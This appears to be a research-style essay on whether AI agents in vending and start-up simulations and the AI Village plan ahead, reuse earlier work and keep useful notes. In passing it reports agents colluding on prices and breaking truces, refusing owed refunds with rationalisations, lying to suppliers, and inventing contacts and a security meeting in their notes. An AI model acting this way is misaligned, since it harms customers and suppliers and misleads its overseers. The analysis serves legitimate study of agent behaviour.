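If the rival notices cheating after one day, the agent should keep its word until only two days are left. If the rival takes a week to notice, cheating becomes profitable with 16 days left.

This assumes that the rival would otherwise keep the agreement to the end, but the rival can do the same calculation. On day 365 neither agent has any future profits to protect, so both should cut their prices. Both can foresee this on day 364, and since keeping the agreement that day can't prevent the next day's price cuts, they have no reason to wait. The same argument applies to day 363, and so on back to the first day. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that two perfectly rational agents who both know which day is the last would never keep a price agreement.

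The conclusion depends on each agent being certain that the other will follow the argument to its end. Suppose the rival may be a simpler agent, which keeps the agreed price until somebody undercuts it. With 30 days left, an agent that cooperates with such a rival until the last day makes $290 more than one that cheats now. If the rival cuts its price today, the cooperative agent loses about $14. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 5% chance that the rival is the simpler kind. With three days left, the chance has to be above 41%. A sensible agent could therefore keep an agreement for most of the year and break it near the end.

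If the Arena agents reasoned like this, their broken agreements should cluster in the final two or three weeks. The only broken agreement whose length was published doesn't fit this pattern well, since Opus 5 promised to keep a truce for a year but broke it after 12 days. The dates of all 11 of its breaches would be a better test. The September games provide no evidence on this question, because the models in them didn't collude and so had no agreements to break.

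### Selling off the stock

The prediction is clearer for stock, because it doesn't depend on what customers or rivals remember. Since leftover cans are worth nothing at the end of Vending-Bench 2, an agent that plans ahead should gradually stop buying. If it sells 10 cans a day and has 120 in stock with 20 days left, it needs only 80 more. An order placed on day 361 of 365 is useless if it takes five days to arrive.

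The agent should also cut its prices if it has too much stock left. Suppose 80 cans remain with five days to go. At $2.50 the agent sells 10 a day, takes $125 and is left with 30 cans. If a price of $2.00 raises sales to 16 a day, it sells all 80 and takes $160. Even selling cans for less than they cost is better than leaving them unsold.

The first Vending-Bench and AutoVend score net worth, which includes unsold stock, so an agent there has no need to sell off its stock before the end. If a can cost $1 and the agent sells it for $0.80, its score falls by $0.20 under net-worth scoring but rises by $0.80 in Vending-Bench 2, where leftover stock counts for nothing. Running the same model under both rules would be a good experiment, because a model that clears its shelves only when leftover stock is worthless must be taking the scoring into account.

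The payment system adds a smaller test. Card payments reach the agent's account within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the agent collects it. Since Vending-Bench 2 scores the bank balance, an agent that is thinking about the deadline should collect the remaining cash just before the run ends. This takes almost no effort, so an agent that forgets has probably lost track of the date or of how it is scored.

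Andon Labs' results page for Vending-Bench 2 plots money by day but not stock or orders, so it can't show directly whether any model sold off its goods. The money curves can still give a hint, because a sell-off should make them steeper at the end. For example, if an agent sells 10 cans a day at $2.50 and replaces them at $1 each, its cash rises by $15 a day before the machine fee. If it stops replacing them, its cash rises by $25 a day, although the business is doing no better.

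AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, describes an Andon Labs chart on which GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude Fable 5 late in the year. This might be because GPT-5.5 ran down its stock and Fable 5 did not. But GPT-5.5 could also have been earning slightly more every day since the summer, or Fable 5 could have begun to make mistakes. The chart is too coarse to distinguish these explanations, because it is marked in steps of $2,000 and selling off $400 of goods would hardly be visible.

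Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, so an empty machine on day 365 would not by itself suggest that the model changed its behaviour near the end. A stock curve would suggest a change only if stock in the machine fell well below its October or November level and storage emptied too.

### A refund, a note and a falling rate

Only a few reported cases point to an end-of-run effect, and they come from three Claude models. In the clearest, Fable 5 reportedly skipped a refund because too little time was left for damage to its reputation to matter. This is the reasoning behind the 35-day rule, and it shows that Fable 5 was at least able to connect a later harm with the number of days in which it could arise.

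It's less certain that the approaching deadline caused Fable 5 to refuse refunds. Fable 5 also used the excuse that its customers were simulated, which it could have used at any time of year. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 rationalised its misbehaviour more than any other model the company had tested. A model already inclined not to pay may use whichever argument is available, and the deadline is an especially good one in the last weeks. The deadline probably mattered if Fable 5 paid similar refunds in the spring, but probably didn't if it refused those too, for other reasons.

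Opus 4.8 kept notes named "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN", which suggests that it had the end of the year in mind. A plan written in the summer would be good evidence of looking ahead, but one written in the last week might be little more than a to-do list. Andon Labs gives only the names, in a list of examples of wasted effort, so we can't tell when the notes were written. Having two plans with the same name, one in capitals, looks more like poor filing than careful preparation. Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, or once every three or four days, and built up a dozen overlapping notes.

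The third case is Opus 5, which reportedly approved a shrinking share of refund requests, reaching 10% at the end. This is the only one of the three cases that describes a change over time. However, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in total across six Arena runs. At $3.50 each, that would be two or three refunds, too few to show a trend. The falling rate may come from other runs, or include refunds that Opus 5 approved but never paid.

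### Why else would refunds fall?

At least four other things could produce the same decline.

| Explanation | When refusals should increase | What should bring refunds back |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-run effect | In the last weeks or months | Extending the run |
| Gradual drift away from the instructions or from earlier habits | Slowly, from early in the year | Restating the instructions |
| Copying its own earlier refusals | Soon after the first few refusals | Removing those refusals from the context window |
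| Greater workload | In busy weeks, whatever the date | Fewer emails |
| Learning that refusals have no cost | After several refusals without consequences | Customers who stop buying |

A heavier workload could lower the approval rate without any change in the agent's attitude. Suppose the agent pays two refunds a week and ignores the other requests. If complaints rise from four a week to 20 as the business grows, its approval rate falls from 50% to 10%, though it still pays as many refunds as before. Counting the refunds paid each week, as well as the percentage approved, would reveal this.

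Copying is plausible because a language model continues the text in front of it. If that text contains six complaints and six refusals, a seventh refusal is a natural continuation. If the agent is copying, compaction should weaken the habit for a while, unless the summary records refusing refunds as a policy. An agent that planned its refusals would refuse just as often right after compaction.

The last explanation in the table seems the most likely for Opus 5, which in one run saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails. TechRepublic reports that the simulation had an address for reporting problems to management, but every message received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened. After months of this, an agent could reasonably conclude that neither customers nor managers would penalise it for refusing refunds. It would then be basing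 its decision on the consequences it expected, but not on the end date.

Other models also refused refunds without mentioning a deadline. When Opus 4.6 kept Bonnie's $3.50, the reasoning Claude World quotes was about the money and the bother of answering emails. Andon Labs describes refusing refunds as a general habit of Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and doesn't tie it to the last weeks. The lies to suppliers weren't limited to the end of the year either, since Opus 5.5 told one as early as day 6.

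An experimenter could distinguish between most of these explanations by copying an Opus 5 run on day 340, with all its notes and emails, then telling one copy that the year will end as planned and another that the run has been extended by a year. Both copies would have the same history of refusals and the same full inbox, so only the stated end date would differ. If the copy with the extra year paid more refunds, the end date matters, but if both refused nine out of ten, the decline has another cause. The experiment would need many copies of each kind, since a difference of one or two refunds could easily be chance.

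### What comes after the last day?

A clear change in behaviour near the end of a run would be good evidence of planning, since simply reacting to a complaint doesn't involve counting the days that remain. But it would show only that the agent was sensitive to its assigned end date. An agent that stops caring about its reputation on day 330 of a 365-day run is acting as if nothing after day 365 matters, which fits an assigned goal much better than a lasting wish to keep the business going.

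The fictional business has a future. The instructions tell the agent that it works for Vendings and Stuff, a company with machines in various locations, and that its performance will be evaluated after a year. Nothing in them suggests that the company will then close. A human manager might leave the machine full and the customers satisfied for whoever came next, even if doing so slightly reduced the final balance.

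But even if an agent behaved the same way until the end of its run, that wouldn't prove it cared about what happened afterwards. An agent that still pays refunds on day 364 may think that refunds are fair, or it may have forgotten the date. Leftover stock could come from the same careless ordering that filled storerooms earlier in the year.

A better test would be to keep the scoring the same but tell the agent that a different manager will take over on day 366 and inherit the stock, suppliers and customers. Leaving drinks priced at $60 in the machine would cost the agent up to $60 in sales and benefit only its successor. If the agent left them there without being told to, and had written beforehand that the next manager would need them, it would be investing in something beyond its own run.

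## Did agents in the AI Village build anything for use after their current goal?

The AI Village comes closer to such a test than the vending simulations, because its agents keep their email addresses, files, websites and memories when the organisers give them a new goal. A readership that an agent builds in November can still be useful in February, even if the organisers didn't mention February in their November instructions.

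AI Digest, which runs the Village, publishes day-by-day accounts of the Village's goals. Claude models write these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies. The summaries focus on the current goal, so they often don't mention what became of earlier work.

### Two fundraisers, a year apart

The first goal, from 2 April to 9 May 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. The four original agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Newer models replaced all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the end. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the agents picked Helen Keller International on the first day, opened a donation page and set up a Twitter account. Over the following weeks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, including regular tweets, a press release and a question-and-answer session.

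Two agents tried to prepare for later in the campaign. o1 wrote comments on Reddit to collect karma (points that other users award) so that it could later post directly in relevant communities. This was an investment, since the comments raised no money themselves, but Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot before it could benefit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email because thanks tend to bring repeat donations, but after drafting the message it made up an email address to send it to.

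When the fundraiser ended, the organisers gave the agents two days to look back and plan ahead. The agents drafted a final report and began planning a "One-Million-Reach" project. A week later they had a different goal, to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hundreds of Twitter followers were an obvious group to invite, but the published accounts don't show whether the agents tried. The agents lost more than eight hours because o3 imagined a 93-person contact list and the others believed it existed.

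The Village ran a second fundraiser in spring 2026, so work from the first one could be useful again. The figures for supporters in 2025 come from the agents' own appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, and count anyone who gave to both charities as two supporters.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Helen Keller International; Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Main agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
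| People in the group chat | Yes | No |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average per supporter | $76 | $30 |

None of the main agents in the second campaign had worked on the first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had retired in February, so anything useful had to reach them through documents and accounts. Very little did. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, the agents believed for weeks that they only had to beat $232, which they had seen on one of Sonnet's old pages. The organiser Adam Binksmith corrected them on 14 April. The agent behind gemini-3-1-pro then rewrote its appeal with the right total in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*. The final report from 2025 presumably contained that total too, so the new agents either couldn't find the report or didn't look for it.

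The first year's donors might have been more useful to the 2026 campaign than any document. If a third of them had given again, at the same average amount, they would have contributed about $660, more than the whole 2026 campaign raised. There is no sign that anyone contacted them, and Sonnet's invented address suggests that the agents never had the donors' emails. GPT-5.4 also had to start again on Twitter, where it attracted barely ten followers.

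The lower total doesn't by itself show that the agents failed to prepare. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes it mainly to a loss of human interest, since the people watching the agents had been the main donors in 2025. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which can't have helped them raise money. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

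Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who follows the Village, describes a different kind of preparation in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Kozobarich reports that the agents worried people would not trust a fundraiser run by AI, so they put more effort into public receipts and ways of verifying the campaign than into reaching donors. Receipts can be a good investment in trust, but only if potential donors look at them.

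In the campaign's final days, GPT-5.4 changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of its web pages. The edits didn't raise more money, but they kept later visitors from thinking they could still donate to the campaign. This is one of the better examples of an agent doing work that would be useful after its goal ended. But Tekofsky says GPT-5.4 was also prone to busywork, such as repeatedly searching the Village's history to "monitor" it, so it may have edited the pages just to fill time.

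### An audience on Substack

From 17 to 28 November 2025, the agents' goal was to start a blog on Substack, a newsletter platform, and find readers. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) reproduces the opening message, which told the agents to be strategic and said they would have a week, or possibly two. Seven agents published their first posts on the first day. Two days later, Claude Haiku 4.5 led a campaign to comment on other people's blogs about data analysis.

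In the second week, most agents were repairing an automated script instead of blogging. Davis (2025), in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, lists ten blogs and how active each was on 27 November. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Opus and Sonnet models had all posted that day. GPT-5 and o3 had published nothing since the first day, and GPT-5.1 had published nothing since the third.

Claude Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November, three days before the goal ended, but did best. Tekofsky reports that it answered comments and private messages and gained 98 subscribers within a week. It also prepared for the future, but only because a message told it to. A stranger wrote that a line by Yeats would be "important soon", and Opus 4.5 saved the line in its memory under the heading "CRITICAL".

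The agents used their new audiences almost immediately. Their next goal was to forecast the effects of AI, and Tekofsky reports that they published their predictions to their followers. The following week, when the agents could choose their own goals, Opus 4.5 chose to correspond with people about philosophy and published another essay.

It kept its audience after the goal changed but gained only eight subscribers, reaching 106 by the time of Tekofsky's review. The organisers' blog dates that review to 2 February (AI Village, 2026).

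In mid-February, almost twelve weeks after the blogging goal had ended, Opus 4.5 wrote a post with Mark Carrigan, a researcher at the University of Manchester, inviting other people to set up their own AI villages. The post gives the Substack as one of two ways to get in touch (Claude Opus 4.5, 2026). This was a new use for something an agent had built earlier, but Carrigan suggested the post, and any agent asked for a contact address will look for one it already has.

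On 6 July 2026, the organisers made the blog an assigned goal again by telling Opus 4.5 to maximise its subscribers. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the number hovered around 1,900 for months and ended between 2,089 and 2,148. If the blog already had about 1,900 subscribers in early July, it had gained far more in the five months before this goal than it did in the four months Opus 4.5 pursued it. AI Digest doesn't explain where the earlier subscribers came from or whether Opus 4.5 did anything to attract them, so we can't count the growth as a return on earlier work.

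During those four months, Opus 4.5 exchanged long letters with a few readers. One of them, Muninn Alder, said they had replied only because Opus 4.5 had been open about the AI arrangement without being asked. "It cost you something to include and it bought you everything," Alder wrote. This resembles an investment in trust, although Opus 4.5 may have been honest without expecting anything in return. Most of the late growth came from a campaign in which it gave out thousands of likes, although Opus 4.5 later wrote that "the most valuable thing I did all goal period was wait."

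After the blogging goal ended in November, Opus 4.5 worked on a census of AI agents and then on a website of short essays. In its account of those weeks, AI Digest doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 kept writing to its 2,000 subscribers. The published accounts also don't include later figures for the other nine blogs from 2025. Two of the agents who wrote those blogs, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, left the Village when the goal ended.

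### Old projects that came back

The script that distracted the bloggers came from a repository (a shared folder of code) that Davis traces to an earlier goal, reducing global poverty. That goal ran from 20 to 31 October 2025. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents spent three days building a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, emailed more than 50 charities and got no replies. They spent the last day trying to fix an indentation error, without success. They then finished another two-week goal, making a puzzle game, before they returned to the poverty code.

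The work on a tool for poor families after the deadline is weak evidence that the agents looked beyond their assigned goal, because o3 had returned to an old project and the rest were responding to its requests for help. Davis couldn't work out what the code did or what depended on it. When he asked in the Village's chat channel for spectators, someone told him that o3 had been "doing its own thing" and had lured the others into helping, which Opus 4.5 later called gullibility.

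The merch shops are a better example. From 26 June to mid-July 2025, the agents competed to make the most profit from their own online shops, and Claude Opus 4 won with $126. The agents then had a two-day holiday to do whatever they liked. They discovered that their T-shirts each came in only one size and spent the holiday trying to fix this, although more sales could no longer help anyone win. They may have wanted the shops to keep working, or they may just have carried on with the problem in front of them. AI Digest doesn't report any sales afterwards, so it's unclear whether the repair was worth making.

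o3 carried a project of its own across a change of goal. In a free week in October, it began writing a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and it was still debugging the bot the following week, when the goal was to build personal websites. A bot like this takes work now and saves work every day once it runs. Unfortunately, AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes one failed run after another.

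The most persistent project was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro's list of computer faults. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* recounts that it wrote "State of the Platform" reports about them in August 2025. In October the organisers asked the agents to stop, explaining that the faults were the agents' own mistakes. In December Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were listing faults again, in an "Atlas of Friction". Binksmith corrected them, and one agreed that continuing would waste time. By February 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had set up a research repository on the subject.

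Gemini's catalogue of faults may have begun as an investment, since it could have saved other agents time later. But the faults didn't exist, and Gemini went back to the catalogue after learning this, when it could no longer help anyone. The catalogue lasted six months because Gemini kept misclicking and blaming the computer.

### A museum of the Village

The agents built the most for later use when they could choose their own work. In the free week of December 2025, they wrote an 11,000-word guide to managing their memories, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025). In January, they elected DeepSeek-V3.2 as leader and started a shared knowledge base. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that the finished archive was stuck on one agent's machine, where the others couldn't reach it.

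The week of 16 February 2026 went much further. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) and a second summary of the same week, AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, give the sequence:

- On Monday, the agents started a "time capsule" and filled it with more than 50 documents about the Village's history.
- By Wednesday, an operations handbook had 46 sections and about 16,500 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had joined that morning, wrote a guide for other agents' first day.
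- On Thursday, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 28 essays, including one on how the Village forgets what it has learned. Claude Opus 4.6 began a log of past events.
- By Friday afternoon, a dozen agents had expanded the log from 55 events to 487.

The handbook and the guide fit the definition of an investment well, because the agents spent time on them that week and only a later reader could benefit. Eight agents also wrote down lessons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 293 days in the Village before it retired.

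But probably few agents read any of this. Kozobarich finds that agents write onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and record lessons that they later have to relearn. This is one observer's judgement, given without counts, but the $232 mistake supports it. Within two months of cataloguing 487 events, the agents got the result of the Village's first project wrong by a factor of more than eight. When Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days of the 2026 fundraiser, it promptly began spamming message boards and waiting around like the agents already there, so it seems to have learned more from the chat than from the handbook.

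The same week, a few days after five people cleaned up a New York park on 14 February following months of planning by the agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to email 34 volunteers and found that the contact list didn't exist anywhere in the agents' systems. Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had each produced a toolkit for organising future community events. For anyone hoping to organise a second clean-up, the contact list would have been more useful than a handbook.

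The organisers' message that Monday may explain much of the record-keeping. It announced Sonnet's retirement, which made the Village's history an obvious topic, and it urged the agents to keep working and "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". An agent can write documents all day without needing anyone's permission or reply, while finding volunteers' addresses is harder and produces much less text.

### Two days' notice

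In July 2026 the organisers switched to giving each of 22 agents a separate goal, and left them to work on these goals for four months, as AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs* describes. On 5 November, Binksmith announced that the goals would end after two more days and that new ones would follow.

Most agents carried on as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added more pages to an animal-welfare website that already had 120,000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 added hundreds of poems to their book. When time ran out, the agents posted their final totals and waited. AI Digest doesn't mention any of them telling readers what would happen next or arranging for someone to maintain a website.

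Claude Opus 5 had less need to prepare. It had been disproving mathematical conjectures and publishing many of the results with scripts that let anyone check them. On the last day, another agent found a weakness in one script, and Opus 5 fixed it within minutes. The results will be just as useful in ten years. But Opus 5 had worked this way for months, so the approaching end doesn't explain its care.

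The agents also had only two days, and they didn't know what their next goals would be. An agent that might have to write novels or play chess the following week has no good way to prepare. It's more telling that so few had made arrangements in the months before, though none of them knew then that the goal would end in November.

### Reasons to drop old work

The organisers sometimes told the agents to move on from an old goal, so an agent that then abandoned its project was not necessarily short-sighted. In December 2025, Binksmith asked them not to spend the free week on their previous goal, to pick "something entirely new" and to note this in their memories. The February message also suggested recording that the old goal was over. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the instructions always include a reminder of the current goal, but nothing comparable reminds an agent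 of its old readers.

The agents also had little time. When they worked four hours a day, an hour spent answering old correspondents would have taken a quarter of an agent's daily time for the new goal. By late 2026 they were working eight hours a day, so the same hour would have taken an eighth.

The rules on contacting people also favour relationships in which the other person writes first. The organisers now require agents to get approval before starting a correspondence, but not before replying. Opus 4.5 could therefore keep writing to readers who had contacted it, while an agent that wanted to approach last year's donors would have needed approval. The organisers introduced the rule because agents kept overestimating how welcome their messages would be.

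It's also hard to attribute a decision to any one agent, because in 2025 people in the chat helped the agents, distracted them and donated money, and agents have always copied each other. Binksmith mentions that an agent sometimes also loses its audience because it forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

Some of the missing evidence may be in the more than a year of agent transcripts that the organisers released to researchers in June 2026. Researchers could count how often agents returned to each of their blogs, shops and mailing lists in the four weeks after the goal changed. Comparing weeks when the organisers told agents to drop old work with weeks when they didn't would show how much of the neglect was due to those instructions.

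### Differences between models and years

Claude models did the most to maintain an audience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent to keep a social media campaign going in the first fundraiser, and Opus 4.5 is the only agent whose readership we can follow across several goals. This is partly because Opus 4.5 has stayed in the Village, whereas o1 and o3 left and had no further chance to develop a long-term project there.

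OpenAI's older models persisted in a less useful way. Tekofsky describes o3 and GPT-5 neglecting assigned goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2, which arrived late in 2025, had not shown o3's habit of abandoning its goals. That is an improvement, but it may make work less likely to carry over from one goal to the next, because an agent that sticks closely to its current goal will also drop the last one more completely.

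The agents of 2026 produced far more than those of 2025, and more of it was meant to last. But better models did not obviously make more use of what they had stored, and sometimes they carried forward a habit instead. In May and June 2026, Opus 4.5 wrote thousands of numbered "fragments" of reflection a day and announced milestones as the count passed 340,000. When its goal changed to surprising the other agents, it hid a riddle in fragment 845,001. In December, the organisers told the agents to maximise their own joy, and Opus 4.5 began numbering its essays.

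## Did their notes and memory carry plans forward?

Writing a note is a small investment. The agent spends time on it now and benefits only if it leads to a better choice later, so time spent on a handbook that nobody opens, like the one in the AI Village, is wasted. For a plan to be useful, the agent must write it down, still have the text after older text leaves the context window, find it again at the right time, and act on it.

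The plan is lost if any step fails. If an agent has written a plan down and each of the other three steps works 80% of the time, the plan affects the later choice only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

### What the agents wrote down

In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, covering the items sold, the stock and whether the day had been good or bad. Backlund and Petersson found that Sonnet never retrieved any of this. The human player used the same scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which a shopkeeper needs again.

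Sonnet's summaries may still have helped a little. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them could have improved its reasoning at the time. Each note also stayed in Sonnet's context window for roughly seven weeks, so Sonnet needed to reopen the scratchpad only for plans that ran longer than that. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also used its scratchpad heavily and sold almost nothing.

A newer simulation makes notes more important. He, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *YC-Bench*, had 12 models run a start-up for a simulated year, beginning with $200,000. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, plus a scratchpad that the program shows it on every turn. About a third of the clients are dishonest and at least triple the work once the agent has accepted a contract. The agent then usually misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward. A note naming such a client takes one command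 and can prevent the same loss months later. (The agent can also look up its record with each client, but it has to think of doing so.)

| Model | Notes written per 100 turns | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | $1.27 million | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | $1.21 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | Over $1 million | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | $394,000 | 0 |
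| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.4 | $14,000 | 2 |

He and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. But a better model may both write more notes and choose better contracts, so this doesn't prove the notes caused the success. Sonnet 4.6 wrote more often than GLM-5 but finished with less than a tenth as much money. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run and nearly doubled its money by repeating the same four commands every turn, so an agent can make a profit with hardly any recorded plan.

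The content of the notes probably mattered more than their number. Opus 4.6 first recorded how the simulation worked, then wrote rules for its own work, and by about turn 25 was listing dishonest clients. In two-thirds of all runs, the agent never wrote such a list.

### What compaction leaves out

*Slipstream* (2026) points out that an agent treats the summary left by compaction as if it were the real history. The agent therefore gets no warning when the summary leaves out a plan.

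*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured the losses in a simulated work project with specific constraints, such as a client's veto on a particular database. After three rounds of compaction, the model got 46% of the constraints right and had lost 53%. It kept working, but replaced the lost decisions with its usual defaults. If the loss rate is constant, about 77% of the constraints survive each round, and only about a fifth would remain after six. The paper promotes an alternative way of storing facts, so its test may be hard on summaries. But the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem, giving the example of a rare but critical instruction that tends to vanish by the third summary.

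Long-term plans are especially easy to lose in this way. An agent that decides in March to buy extra cola for the summer may not mention the plan again until June, so a summary of recent business is likely to leave it out and keep details that come up every few days, such as the price of cola.

In Vending-Bench 2, a plan that exists only in the model's context window is unlikely to last the year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, and Andon Labs says a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens per run, so the window must fill up hundreds of times.

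Compaction may also explain part of Claude Opus 4.8's poor result. Andon Labs ran the model again with less reasoning, and it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had more than twice as many compactions. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning made the model forget sooner. This is plausible, but less reasoning could also have improved its decisions directly. A better test would be to enlarge the context window at the highest setting.

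Opus 4.8 rewrote one strategy document about 100 times per run, or once every 30 to 60 messages, which was probably less harmful than it looks. Opus 4.6 updated its scratchpad about once every 18 turns in YC-Bench, where it came first. The dozen overlapping notes were probably more harmful, because an agent that opens "biz_state" can easily miss a plan it saved in "BUSINESS_STATE".

### Does a larger context window help?

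Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times each. The agents did worse with larger windows, which suggests that forgetting wasn't the main reason they failed. Agents with the smallest window needed notes the most, but they didn't use their memory tools noticeably more. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in early 2025, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

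He and colleagues ran a similar test on four newer models, letting them see their last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns. Three of the models did best with 30 turns. GPT-5.4 Mini finished with 123% more money than with 20 turns, and Gemini 3 Flash with 27% more. GPT-5.4 did best with 20. With 30, it never learned to accept, staff and start a contract in a single turn, and it completed over 60% fewer tasks. More history seems to improve performance up to a point and then reduce it, though each result averages only three runs.

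Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its context window filled up. Across nine models, the correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that growing input length alone can't explain why the agents stopped.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation adds little support. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the data fit anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro; without it, the correlation is 0.81. That model stopped selling on day 25, 86 days before its window filled, and its average and worst results are identical, which suggests they come from a single run.

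Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that a full context window makes agents stop selling. Both events are counted in simulated days, so a model that does little each day tends to reach both later. The figures are also averages for each model, so they can't show whether an individual agent stopped selling soon after its own window filled.

Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their context windows had filled, three of them within a week, as we would expect if they had lost something they needed. But when Backlund and Petersson read through the runs, they usually found a different cause. An agent would assume that an order had arrived by the morning of its delivery date, fail to restock the machine and then pursue an imaginary emergency. A better memory would not have prevented this, because the agent had misunderstood the delivery email.

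### Luna's attendance policy

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, wrote an employee handbook with an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged more training but took no further action until Andon Labs stepped in.

Andon Labs wrote that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), but it had probably not been deleted. Stan's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. So Luna had written and stored the policy but didn't look for it for months.

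It's less clear that finding the policy changed Luna's mind. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that a manager told Luna that the policy existed and had to be enforced, and that Luna first proposed only a formal warning. Luna may have responded to what its managers seemed to want, since being asked whether an employee is still a good fit is a strong hint. Its earlier patience may have been reluctance to punish anyone. Andon Labs could test this by making two copies of Luna with its history up to just before the reminder, then telling one only to reread the handbook and asking the other only about the employee.

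Reminder tools like those in Vending-Bench 2 and Project Vend solve part of this problem, because the agent doesn't have to remember that a note exists. But a reminder set for a date wouldn't have helped Luna much, since it needed to see the policy whenever someone arrived late. The policy would have had to appear next to each attendance record.

### Rules that the agents broke

An agent can see its own rule and still ignore it. In one YC-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind Luna, wrote in its scratchpad on turn 7 that it would take one task at a time. It also wrote a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them, and over the whole run it averaged about seven at once. The program showed it the scratchpad every turn, so it didn't have to look for the note.

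He and colleagues treat this as a gap between reasoning and action. However, they also instructed every agent to run several tasks at once when possible, so Sonnet may have remembered its own rule but put the instructions first. Ignoring the formula was still a mistake, because 41% of its 17 failed tasks would have succeeded if it had assigned all eight employees to them.

Grok 4.20 noted that its money would last only another month and later accepted a contract from a client whose previous tasks had all failed. Even Opus 4.6 once took work in August from a client it had blacklisted.

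In Project Vend, Claudius announced the end of its discount codes but was offering them again within days. The cause is harder to identify here because Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius had written the decision in its notes. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial challenges in the first phase, but also blames the model's training to be helpful. Claudius may have forgotten the new policy, or remembered it and given in to the next customer who asked.

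Better prompts later reduced the unwise discounts, but this doesn't show whether the agent had been forgetting or had found it hard to refuse. A rule in the prompt helps with forgetting because it is always in view, and it may also help with refusing because it carries the operator's authority.

In the second phase of Project Vend, Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, told Claudius never to price anything below a 50% margin and to "execute with discipline", but then approved most requests for leniency. Anthropic found that the two agents sometimes chatted all night. In one of these conversations, an agent listed "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey" among their achievements. These notes were probably of no use to the shop.

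Notes can also preserve mistakes. After Claudius had spent a night and a morning insisting that it was a person, its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security team explained that someone had altered Claudius as an April Fool's joke. The invented explanation apparently helped Claudius return to normal, but an invented supplier price in its notes could mislead an agent for months.

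### Learning from feedback in AutoVend

The AutoVend agents could keep lessons in their notebooks, but Shi and colleagues describe a case where this didn't help. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash gave four instructions to stock machines with four units each of a product when the warehouse had only three. The simulator rejected all four, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it gave the same four impossible instructions and corrected them the same way.

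A short rule to check each product's stock before restocking would have prevented this mistake and many others, but GLM either didn't write one or didn't follow it. The mistake itself cost little because a rejected instruction doesn't trigger the 35-yuan visit fee, so an agent with 6,000 characters of notes could reasonably leave it out of them.

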